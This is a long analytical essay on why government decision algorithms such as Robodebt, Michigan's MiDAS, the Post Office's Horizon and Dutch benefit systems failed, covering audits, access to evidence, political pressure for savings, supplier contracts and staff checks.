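The Netherlands Court of Audit tested individual systems against standards it had to write itself in 2021, because the government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms. Its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the auditors then chose nine systems in use, one from each of nine organisations, favouring those with large effects on the public and a high risk of misuse.

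Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. They matched traffic fines to number plates, judged whether drivers were medically fit, and checked benefit payments. The other six had faults of varying seriousness:

- Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.
- The office responsible for identity documents couldn't verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, so it might have missed discrimination.
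- The migration directorate and the identity office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.
- The police didn't check their crime forecasting system for bias.

Because the auditors deliberately picked risky systems, the failure rate of two in three doesn't apply to Dutch government software in general. They were looking for missing safeguards, so a system could fail without having made wrong decisions. For example, an agency can lack a bias check and still have an unbiased model.

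The minister for digitisation promised action at once, but the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The audit also warned against simply switching systems off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

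### Did the audits change anything?

A later Dutch audit allows a rough check of this argument. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about AI and counted 433 systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and the auditors saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Only 5 percent of the systems were in the public register of algorithms, so two years after the first tests, outsiders still could not see most of them.

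A second police system did better in a May 2026 audit. The software, called iTrechter, searches data from number plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime, and a motorway team decides which cars to stop. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit), tested the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and a profile expires after at most a year, which limits how long a bad one can do harm.

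But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for iTrechter. They also didn't record the outcomes of hits for the motorway team's profiles, so nobody could calculate how often a hit led to a real offence. In the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the auditors added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. In 2022 the auditors had criticised the same force for failing to check its forecasting system for bias.

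Dutch police have discontinued that forecasting system, according to a headline linked from NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024), but the headline doesn't show whether the audit was the reason. The auditors also keep finding systems to correct. In the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), they asked for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses to select exports for checks.

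A warning about the Dutch probation service's risk software went unheeded for years. The software helps to predict whether someone will reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and decisions on early release. Researchers warned the justice ministry about it in 2020 but couldn't force anyone to act. In February 2026 inspectors concluded that the software was wrong 20 percent of the time, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. The service uses it in about 44,000 cases a year, so that error rate would mean around 8,800 wrong assessments.

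Dutch scrutiny of government software is now probably among the most thorough anywhere, and much of it grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. Because it came after the disaster in the Netherlands, it is hard to treat good auditing as the reason some other countries avoided one. The audits do seem to find faults that nobody had complained about. Whether agencies then fix those faults depends on ministers and managers, and the police have a mixed record of doing so.

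### Who gets to see the evidence?

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, tested whether access to evidence decides most disputes over algorithms, as the different outcomes for Castleton and the *Bates* claimants might suggest. The study covered 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, found through legal databases, regulators' announcements, news investigations and campaigners' lists. They came from 19 countries, although most were American, and concerned jobs, housing, healthcare, policing, credit, public benefits and online platforms.

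Stewart sorted the disputes by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they had only the results or visible patterns in them. A challenge counted as won if it led to a settlement of at least US$50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a regulator's formal finding.

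| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open | Share of closed cases won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six challenges that failed despite full access were lawsuits against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what users post. The only challenge that succeeded without access was in California, where public anger and pressure from legislators made the state unemployment agency reverse mass lockouts of claimants.

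A detailed explanation of the decision made little difference to whether a challenge succeeded. Challengers with access to evidence won 94 percent of the time, whether they got a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success, and this caution is reasonable because a strong case could produce both. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order more disclosure in cases that already look strong, and agencies with something to hide may settle once the other side has the documents.

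The coding creates further problems. Stewart coded every case alone and, on recoding 50 of them two weeks later, gave 47 the same access rating. That shows consistency, but another researcher might have judged differently. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule creates some of the link between access and winning.

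Several entries look doubtful. Stewart lists SyRI as a win with full access, although the Dutch court criticised the state for keeping the risk model secret. The case list contains 13 defeats without access, while the main table has 10. Three of those 13 were brought by Uber and Lyft drivers whose contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, and better evidence about the algorithm would probably not have helped them. These details matter because there are so few cases without access. If SyRI were counted as a win without access and all 13 defeats were included, the share of wins without access would be 2 in 15, or 13 percent. The gap between cases with and without access would still be very large.

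The bigger limitation for explaining disasters is that the data show who won but not how long it took. Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, MiDAS and Horizon all appear as wins with full access. Horizon had been producing false shortfalls for about 20 years by the time the claimants won. A country could have a perfect record in Stewart's table even if it let every bad system run for a decade.

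The kind of evidence people need also depends on the system. A clear explanation would have helped Robodebt recipients a lot, because once they knew that the department had averaged a year's pay, they could check the claim against their payslips, if those still existed. But a sub-postmaster could know exactly how Horizon calculated a shortfall and still have no way to find the bug that caused it.

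Stewart proposes a right to test the system without suing. After an adverse decision, a person could submit altered inputs up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. A Robodebt recipient could have entered the real dates of a job and seen the debt disappear. For fraud detection, where open testing could teach people how to avoid being caught, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

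Agencies can resist even a well-supported challenge in many ways. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes and found that organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the routes for complaint or kept the system opaque. Some made small concessions to gain time. Victories were often partial or reversible, and regulators struggled too. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, has not complied with European privacy fines, and regulators have little leverage because it has no assets or offices in the EU. A government department can't avoid its own country's courts that way, but someone still has to bring the case.

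## The case that political pressure made the difference

Australian government officials wrote that Robodebt was unlawful more than four months before the cabinet approved the scheme. One explanation is that the systems did what ministers wanted, which was to find fraud and savings quickly. The government did not act on warnings because doing so would have meant giving up money it was already counting on. On this view, other countries avoided such disasters because nobody had promised a sum like that, or because somebody could refuse to pursue it.

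If this is right, the warnings about Robodebt should have faded as the savings became firmer. The savings should also have depended on the practice the warnings were about.

### A billion dollars

The conservative coalition that won Australia's 2013 election had made budget control its second priority. Its leader, Tony Abbott, had said in an interview that he wanted to tell public servants how to carry out his policies, rather than wait for them to tell him. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission saw these remarks as part of the climate in which officials devised Robodebt.

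The idea came from the Department of Human Services, before Morrison took the job. In a November 2014 email published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, one official estimated that the savings would "likely approach $1b" over four years. He suggested that the department might use them to pay for other spending. The scheme was therefore valuable to the department as well as to ministers.

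The May 2015 budget included a welfare integrity package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The proposal projected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first three tax years, or about A$1,270 for each of 866,857 reviews. But if only a quarter of the people reviewed owed anything, as in the old manual checks, those in debt would have had to owe an average of about A$5,100. The Royal Commission thought the manual checks had probably already found most of the overpaid money.

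The government raised its expectations before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot. It added two more tax years in the budget update at the end of 2015, and another three a year later. Don Moynihan and four co-authors, who studied the scheme as a failure of public administration, put the eventual goal at A$4.77 billion, including lower staff costs.

### How the legal warning disappeared

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law. On 7 November 2014, policy officials in Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". They couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. Two officials who had attended the early meetings later told the anti-corruption commission that they had found the plan laughable, or so bad it made them want to swear. They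 hadn't shared this reaction with the other department.

On 18 December a Social Services lawyer cautiously confirmed the problem, writing that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". A former director in the department remembered the advice as much firmer, telling the Royal Commission it was "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported.

Social Services did raise the need for a new law with Human Services in January and February 2015, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The warning then got as far as ministers before it vanished:

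- On 12 February, Human Services sent ministers a minute noting that the method would need a change in the law.
- On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legal changes.
- On 27 February, a Human Services official told Social Services that the revised plan wouldn't use averaging. He deleted averaging from the draft and added that the way of assessing income would not change. The anti-corruption commission later found that this was deliberate deception.
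- By 3 March, the draft for the cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary.
- On 25 March, the cabinet's spending committee approved it.

Expected savings fell only slightly, from A$1.2 billion in the February minute to A$1.1 billion in the final proposal. Most of those savings depended on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

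A new law would have been difficult to pass because it would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the government had no majority in the Senate. A bill could have failed or taken many months, and officials wanted the measure in the May budget.

### Did ministers apply the pressure?

The two Australian inquiries disagree about whether political pressure made the difference. The Royal Commission was dismayed by how far public servants would go to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected every adverse finding.

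The anti-corruption commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he hadn't asked officials to avoid new legislation, and the officials who gave evidence supported him. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. Ministers on the spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and relied on summaries from the finance department.

The commission blamed the first deception partly on a rushed timetable and on a senior official who put unreasonable pressure on her staff. It also found that the compliance branch was profoundly ignorant of social security law. Some of the designers honestly thought they were only extending an old practice of averaging someone's income when an officer could not find better evidence.

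This makes it hard to argue that a minister ordered an unlawful scheme. A weaker version of the political explanation is still possible, in which ministers make their wishes known and set a deadline, and officials work out how to meet them. Moynihan and colleagues write that senior officials knew how much ministers wanted savings, so the forecasts became targets in practice. One of the scheme's designers shared a colleague's reservations but felt he had no time to act on them, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

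Ignorance of the law is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the compliance branch had lawyers in the same department but didn't properly involve them. The anti-corruption commission thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form, and getting it would have taken time.

### Defending the scheme in 2017

By December 2016 the government had plenty of evidence that something was wrong with Robodebt. Australia's main welfare advocacy body had written to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, about inaccurate debts and unfair penalties. Tudge said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and warned that people might end up in prison. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at this point. Instead, ministers attacked their critics in the media and insisted that the system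 hadn't changed.

Lawyers inside the government were less confident. On 10 January 2017, a lawyer in Human Services told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). He wanted urgent advice from the government's central legal office. Social Services got a more favourable opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. She cited no statute or court ruling, and the Royal Commission found that she had been under pressure. Officials gave her opinion to the ombudsman, whose report helped ministers defend the scheme.

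In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked the firm to finish it, and the letters continued for another 15 months.

The Royal Commission found that one minister, Christian Porter, had misled the public about the scheme's fairness and lawfulness, and that another, Stuart Robert, had quoted accuracy figures "which he knew could not be right". Bill Shorten, a minister from the rival party, read out that passage when the report appeared (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

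The budget explains this later stage less clearly. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to hire many temporary staff, and it became clear that the promised savings would never arrive. By 2018, officials were probably protecting themselves and their ministers from blame as much as protecting the budget. The government eventually had to refund the money it had collected and pay compensation.

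### When an error counts as a saving

Moving the burden of proof to citizens made Robodebt's forecasts look achievable. Suppose a department writes to 1,000 people, of whom 250 really owe A$2,000 each. Sixty percent don't reply, and the rate is the same whether or not they owe money. Everyone who replies gets a correct result.

| | The department must prove the debt | The recipient must disprove it |
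| --- | --- | --- |
| Debts among people who reply | 100 | 100 |
| Debts among people who don't reply | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong debts | 0 | 450 |
| Savings on paper | A$500,000 | A$1.4 million |

The second method appears to save almost three times as much, but A$900,000 of the total comes from people who owe nothing. An official who fixed the error would appear to have cut the government's savings by 64 percent. The first method also needs staff to collect evidence, which makes it look even worse.

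Human Services saw something like this in its own data. In November 2014, staff applied averaging to a set of past cases, and 94 percent of them produced a debt. Another internal paper recorded that averaging raised the debts by 13 percent. Given the results of the manual checks, the 94 percent figure should have caused concern, but it could also be read as proof that the measure would pay for itself.

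The scheme then measured its success by gross savings, not accuracy. Moynihan and colleagues point out that the department treated silence as agreement with the debt, so a letter that never arrived seemed to confirm that the software was right. Some recipients also agreed to a debt by accident when they clicked "Next" below a long legal text they hadn't finished reading.

Compliance officers had raised these problems in early 2016, before the full launch, and managers dismissed them.

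### Why so few people objected

If a tax office tried a scheme like Robodebt on company directors, it would hear from their accountants within days. Robodebt's letters went mostly to people with little money, who didn't know each other and often didn't understand the calculation. Some didn't want to ask a former employer for payslips because that meant admitting they had been on benefits.

The politics also favoured enforcement. The Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule, but politicians on both sides had talked for years as if it were common. The 2015 package paired Robodebt with a taskforce that included federal police, and ministers often mentioned the two together. Critics of the debt letters could easily seem to be defending fraud.

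Moynihan and colleagues conclude that politicians underestimate how risky such failures are, given how much the public hates automated punishment. This is partly true, but the damage often comes late. Australia's coalition won the May 2019 election while the letters were still going out, and lost power only in 2022. Mark Rutte stayed prime minister after the Dutch scandal.

### The Netherlands and Michigan

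Dutch governments took a harder line on benefit fraud after 2010, when a new cabinet depended on the support of Geert Wilders's far-right party. The tax office had gone through years of cuts and often paid childcare benefits before it could check the claims. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that in 2013 the government gave the office a larger budget on the condition that it reduced fraud. Soon afterwards the office began using its risk model for childcare benefits. The article was written by members of a project that contributed to the case against SyRI, so it isn't neutral, but the parliamentary record also shows MPs demanding stricter rules in 2013.

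The condition gave the tax office a reason to find fraud, much as the forecast did in Australia. If the office had investigated suspicious childminding agencies and cleared most of their customers, it would have had little to show for the extra money. But families had been losing whole years of benefit under the all-or-nothing rule since the mid-2000s, before the fraud campaign made the harm much larger.

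Michigan's agency had a more direct financial interest. Its unemployment fund had borrowed heavily from the federal government during the recession. The agency expected MiDAS to do work that staff had done, and it cut roughly a third of its workforce around the time it introduced the system. Federal law requires states to add a penalty of at least 15 percent when someone obtains benefits by fraud, and Michigan's penalty was 400 percent.

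Much of the penalty money went into a fund that the agency could spend on its own administration. The fund held about US$3 million before MiDAS and grew more than twentyfold in just over a year. Nobody has shown that managers wanted false accusations, but they had fewer staff to notice errors, and the growing balance suggested that the system was working.

### Three recent tests

Britain set up similar incentives in 2025. In August the government announced that it would use travel records to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and expected to save £350 million over five years. The tax authority then stopped payments to about 23,500 families, many of whom had only been on holiday. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out from Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records showed a departure and no return. Parents had to prove they still lived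 in Britain.

By the end of October, journalists had found dozens of families with the same story. The tax authority apologised and began reviewing the cases. It also agreed to check employment records and to give people a month to reply before it stopped any payment. A family with two children went without about £43 a week, or about £173 over a four-week gap, until the arrears came through.

This failure was contained even though there was a public savings figure, so a figure alone doesn't produce a disaster. It probably mattered that parents could see the mistake immediately. Someone accused of having emigrated knows whether they have, while a Robodebt recipient might believe they had made a mistake on an old form. British ministers could also end the practice of stopping payments first and still look for people who really had left.

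The failure of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is harder to explain by pressure to save money. The system's software can suspend or cancel the benefits of unemployed people who miss appointments or refuse work. The ombudsman found that it unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, Shepparton News reported. Nobody had updated the system after the law changed, which seems better explained by neglect than by a budget target.

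The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was in charge, paused one group of cancellations in September 2024 and further penalties in 2025. Some people have since received back pay or compensation, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. In August 2026, the department's head promised to restart each penalty only once he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would follow the law, according to DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026).

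Two of the penalties returned on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel payments to people who don't meet a reconnection requirement within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse work. DEWR expects to bring back the rest in early 2027.

Welfare groups on the department's own advisory panel objected that it hadn't shown how it would prevent more unfair decisions, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). Callers routinely waited more than three hours for help with a penalty. The department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. If even 1 percent of decisions at that volume were wrong, 800 people a year would lose their income by mistake.

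The pause lasted 25 months, a long time for a government under strong pressure to penalise people. Robodebt's online system stopped for only a few months in 2017 and resumed with the same averaging. The two pauses may have differed because ministers now know how much an unlawful scheme can harm them. But the government never seriously considered ending the penalties permanently, and few voters seem to have asked it to.

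The third test is too recent to judge. In August 2026 the Australian parliament amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, writes that the law will remove 240,000 people from the scheme, let a computer program make decisions and take away a right of appeal. The article is openly hostile to the law but mentions denials about the role of automation. It emphasizes that 36 senators didn't vote, but an absent Australian senator is usually paired with an opponent who also doesn't vote, so the result stays the same.

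The pressure to save is clear. In 2023 Australia's federal and state governments set a target of limiting annual growth in the scheme's cost to 8 percent by July 2026. If the description of the law is right, parliament has also given the government the permission that Robodebt never had. Requiring a statute before a machine may make decisions gives little protection when a parliamentary majority wants the savings enough to pass one.

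### Every government wants to save money

The obvious objection is that nearly all governments want to save money, including those that avoided disaster, and a pressure they all share can't explain why their results differ. Finland's tax administration relied on automation to hold down staff costs, and Sweden's employment service was cutting jobs when its wrong sanctions became public.

The way each system saved money partly explains the difference. Finland's tax computers saved staff time, and a wrong decision added nothing to that saving and probably reduced it, since an official would have to deal with the complaint. Robodebt, Michigan's penalties and the British travel checks saved money by taking it from people or by not paying them. In those systems, a wrong decision counted towards the savings target until somebody overturned it.

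Deadlines differed too, and so did the position of the people who could refuse.

| Case | Money expected from claimants | Deadline | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | A$1.1 billion from the first three tax years | May 2015 budget | Social Services objected, then gave way |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Extra funding tied to less fraud | New penalties passed in about six months | The Council of State could only advise |
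| MiDAS | Fourfold penalties | None known | Nobody inside the agency is known to have tried |
| British child benefit | £350 million over five years | None known | The tax authority changed course after press reports |
| Finnish immigration permits | None | Long queues, but no fixed date | A parliamentary committee refused |
| Austrian job scoring | None directly | Planned national launch | The data protection authority banned it |

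The table fits the political explanation fairly well, but the evidence is uneven. Australia's Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents, including cabinet papers, and nobody has searched the Finnish or Austrian files in the same way. Those files may contain forecasts and ignored warnings that no one has had a reason to look for.

Horizon doesn't fit this explanation at all, and it shows that an organisation can resist bad news without political pressure. No minister had promised savings from sub-postmasters' shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted people for years largely to protect its own money and its reputation for reliable accounts.

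The comparison does suggest that a refusal works better when it comes from someone who doesn't share the deadline. Social Services was in the same ministerial portfolio as the department it was supposed to check, and it was preparing the same budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs a new law should go to the cabinet with the proposal, and that the proposal should state whether the government's central legal office has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. By February 2026 the government had adopted these rules, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Under them, the ministers who approved Robodebt would have received the December 2014 advice with the proposal, but they might not have read it, because their committee mostly read summaries.

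## The case that contracts and staff skill made the difference

The Post Office never held the full evidence about its own accounting system, because Fujitsu kept the error logs and the detailed transaction data. Many governments buy software on similar terms, which reformers see as a cause of disasters. An agency that can't inspect its software will miss errors, and if it can't change the software, it has to ask the supplier to correct the ones it finds.

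The argument also concerns staff skill, because a right to inspect software is little use if nobody at the agency can exercise it. Someone has to know both that Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight and that the software estimates those earnings by dividing a year's pay by 26. If a lawyer knows only the first fact and a programmer only the second, neither will see that the debts are wrong.

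If this explanation is right, the agencies behind the disasters should have been unable to see or fix what was going wrong.

### Who controlled MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency spent 26 months and US$44.4 million replacing a mainframe that was about 30 years old, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The agency celebrated launching the new system on time and under budget.

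Two firms did most of the outside work. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt a product it already sold. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had helped the state write its request for proposals and then ran the project office. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the firms and the agency divided the work. The agency supplied "logic trees", branching rules that led from a claimant's answers to a finding, and FAST turned them into code. An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled those rules. The agency had been treating claimants' failure to respond as fraud since before it hired FAST.

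CSG's advice was mixed. It recommended spreading earnings evenly over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable details, and the agency adopted this. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find people guilty of fraud. But it advised that MiDAS should only propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire should make clear what the accusation was and that a reply was required. The agency ignored both of these recommendations.

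MiDAS is therefore poor evidence that governments fail because they lose control to suppliers. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports the supplier's view that the system worked as the state intended and that officials talked about turning it off only after newspapers took up the story.

Claimants couldn't see inside MiDAS because the state and its suppliers refused to disclose the algorithms, according to *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*, published by the Sugar Law Center, which sued the state. Court records and testimony showed that a claimant could face a fraud charge for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu of reasons for seeking benefits. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings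 when claimants' lawyers challenged them.

### Suing the suppliers

Five claimants sued FAST, CSG and several agency supervisors in 2017. The constitutional guarantee of due process mostly binds governments, so the firms argued that the claimants couldn't use it against them. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2022), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan disagreed because the firms' employees had worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. The claimants could therefore sue the firms as if they were part of the state.

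The claimants still gained little from this ruling. The judge had refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS accused, and one of the five claimants had dropped out. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) then ruled for the two remaining supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST had helped to write the unclear forms, and no jury decided who was right.

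The claimants dropped the suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four received US$180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and both firms said they would have won at trial. The payment was about 0.4 percent of what MiDAS cost to build, so it is unlikely to worry future suppliers.

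Replacing the system has taken much longer than building it. Michigan signed a contract with Deloitte in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), and Kohl gives an estimated cost of US$78 million. The tax functions are now live, and the agency scheduled the benefits functions for later in 2026, according to its *MiUI Unemployment Update*. That would be about 11 years after the agency stopped letting the old system find fraud by itself.

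Kohl adds that MiDAS became the basis for commercial software that other states could buy, and that most states now use outside firms' systems to flag suspicious claims. Under federal guidance from November 2023, states may not let such systems decide a case without human review.

### The price of Horizon's records

Horizon fits the argument about contracts much better. When a sub-postmaster disputed a shortfall, the most useful evidence was Fujitsu's archive of every keystroke and transaction at the branch. The contract entitled the Post Office to 720 requests for archived data a year, and it had to pay for more. With about 12,000 branches around 2010, that came to one request a year for every 17 branches. Each check used up part of this allowance, while accepting Horizon's balance was free, and the Post Office often didn't ask for the data.

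Sir Wyn Williams's inquiry found that Fujitsu employees knew the Horizon system had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Requiring a supplier to report every known fault seems an obvious remedy.

Requiring a supplier to report faults to its customer assumes that the customer wants to know about them. In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a bug that had produced false balances at about 60 branches. The meeting notes listed the risks of telling the branches, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and harm to court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing its figures. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, was tried that autumn. A duty to report faults only to the Post Office wouldn't have helped her. Fujitsu would also have had to tell the courts or the sub-postmasters,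 who weren't parties to its contract.

The Post Office has also found it very hard to leave Horizon. It tried to build a replacement itself, but Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that costs rose and the project was labelled "unachievable". Fujitsu's contract has been extended repeatedly, and the company may stay until 2028. The government is looking for another supplier to run Horizon until a new system is ready, which may not be until 2033, 34 years after the first installations.

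Even the present version of Horizon may be less reliable than people assumed. In the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), Williams wrote that he had initially assumed it was far more robust than its predecessors, but that evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters might not fully support this. He left the details to a later volume, which in mid-2026 was unlikely to appear before September, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

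### A secret formula in Idaho

In 2011, Idaho's Medicaid programme began using a new formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell sharply. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked how the formula worked, and the state replied that it was a trade secret. He sued in 2012, and the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

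The secret formula was a spreadsheet. The state had derived it from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or implausible. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results for many people and violated their right to due process.

The software supplier introduced errors into Arkansas's home care algorithm, which a state court later stopped. Under questioning in court, the algorithm's designer recognised that the supplier had used a version that ignored diabetes problems. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. A nurse and a programmer could have found both mistakes in an afternoon by running a few invented patients through the software. Secrecy probably did less harm in these states than having nobody whose job was to test the results.

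### The clauses reformers want

Reformers have turned these experiences into a fairly consistent list of contract terms.

| Clause | What the agency could then do | Case where it was needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to code and decision rules | Compare the software with the statute | Arkansas home care |
| Free access to logs | Trace a disputed result | Horizon |
| Duty to report known faults | Warn the people affected | Horizon |
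| Right to test before and after launch | Find errors using realistic cases | Illinois child welfare scores |
| Supplier liability | Recover the cost of repairs and compensation | MiDAS |
| Exit terms, such as data export and handover | Change supplier without years of extensions | Horizon |

The City of Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2018. A group of public buyers working with the European Commission used them as the basis for EU model clauses, which it updated in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The EU clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, hand over technical documentation, help the agency explain decisions to the people affected, and cooperate with audits.

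The EU clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, where much of the bargaining takes place. They are also written for AI as the AI Act defines it, which excludes software that only applies rules people wrote down. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon would probably fall outside that definition, though an agency could use the clauses anyway.

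The United States went further in helping agencies leave a supplier. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that prevent dependence on one supplier, with terms on ownership and on moving data and models elsewhere. The instruction doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid.

Most of these terms give rights to the agency. In Michigan the agency already controlled the decision rules, so the first clause in the table would have changed nothing. Claimants' lawyers there instead want legislators to require public review of such systems, which would help people whose agency does not want to examine its own system.

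### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's employment department, DEWR, failed to check a report it had bought about its own software. It paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of automated penalties for unemployed people, and published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the Amato case, the most important court ruling on Robodebt, and misspelled the judge's name.

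The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte gave back the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings hadn't changed. The main one was that reviewers couldn't trace the rules in the software back to the legislation.

The invented quotation didn't affect anybody's benefits. But the department had hired outsiders to find out whether its software followed the law, and it then published their report without anyone looking up the best-known case in the field. Australia's digital agency had already drafted model clauses on suppliers' use of AI, but such terms would have helped only a little, because requiring a supplier to disclose its use of AI doesn't ensure that anyone checks the footnotes.

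Human Services got even less from its review of Robodebt. In 2017 it paid the consultancy PwC about A$850,000 for the work. PwC presented slides but never delivered a final report, and the department didn't insist on one.

### The staff who used to check

Robodebt removed the caseworkers who used to check mismatches. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and four colleagues, whose work the University of Queensland describes in *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, explain the failure through limits on what an organisation can do or notice. The software had its own limits, management restricted what workers could do, and politics encouraged leaders to see claimants as suspects. The department's risk plan listed only one danger, a possible shortage of resources. The government's Digital Transformation Agency, which existed to advise on such projects, reported that the department had "locked out"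 its experts.

Michigan lost its checks in a similar way, through job cuts. Fraud findings that involved staff were wrong less often than those the computer made alone, though Charette later put the computer-only error rate at 85 percent, which narrows the gap slightly. Staff may have received easier cases. Some also applied the same logic trees as the computer, so an examiner could follow instructions perfectly and still accuse an innocent person.

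An agency can use probability to work out how many skilled checkers it needs. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and a clerk checks *m* decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*.

| System | Share wrong | Files to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS, computer alone | 85% | 2 |
| Robodebt | 59% | 4 |
| A system with a few errors | 1% | About 300 |
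| Horizon, branch accounts each month | Perhaps 0.3% | About 1,000 |

The Horizon figure is a rough guess based on 40 wronged sub-postmasters a month and about 12,000 branches. It also assumes that the checker can recognise an error, which in Horizon's case required an engineer with access to the logs.

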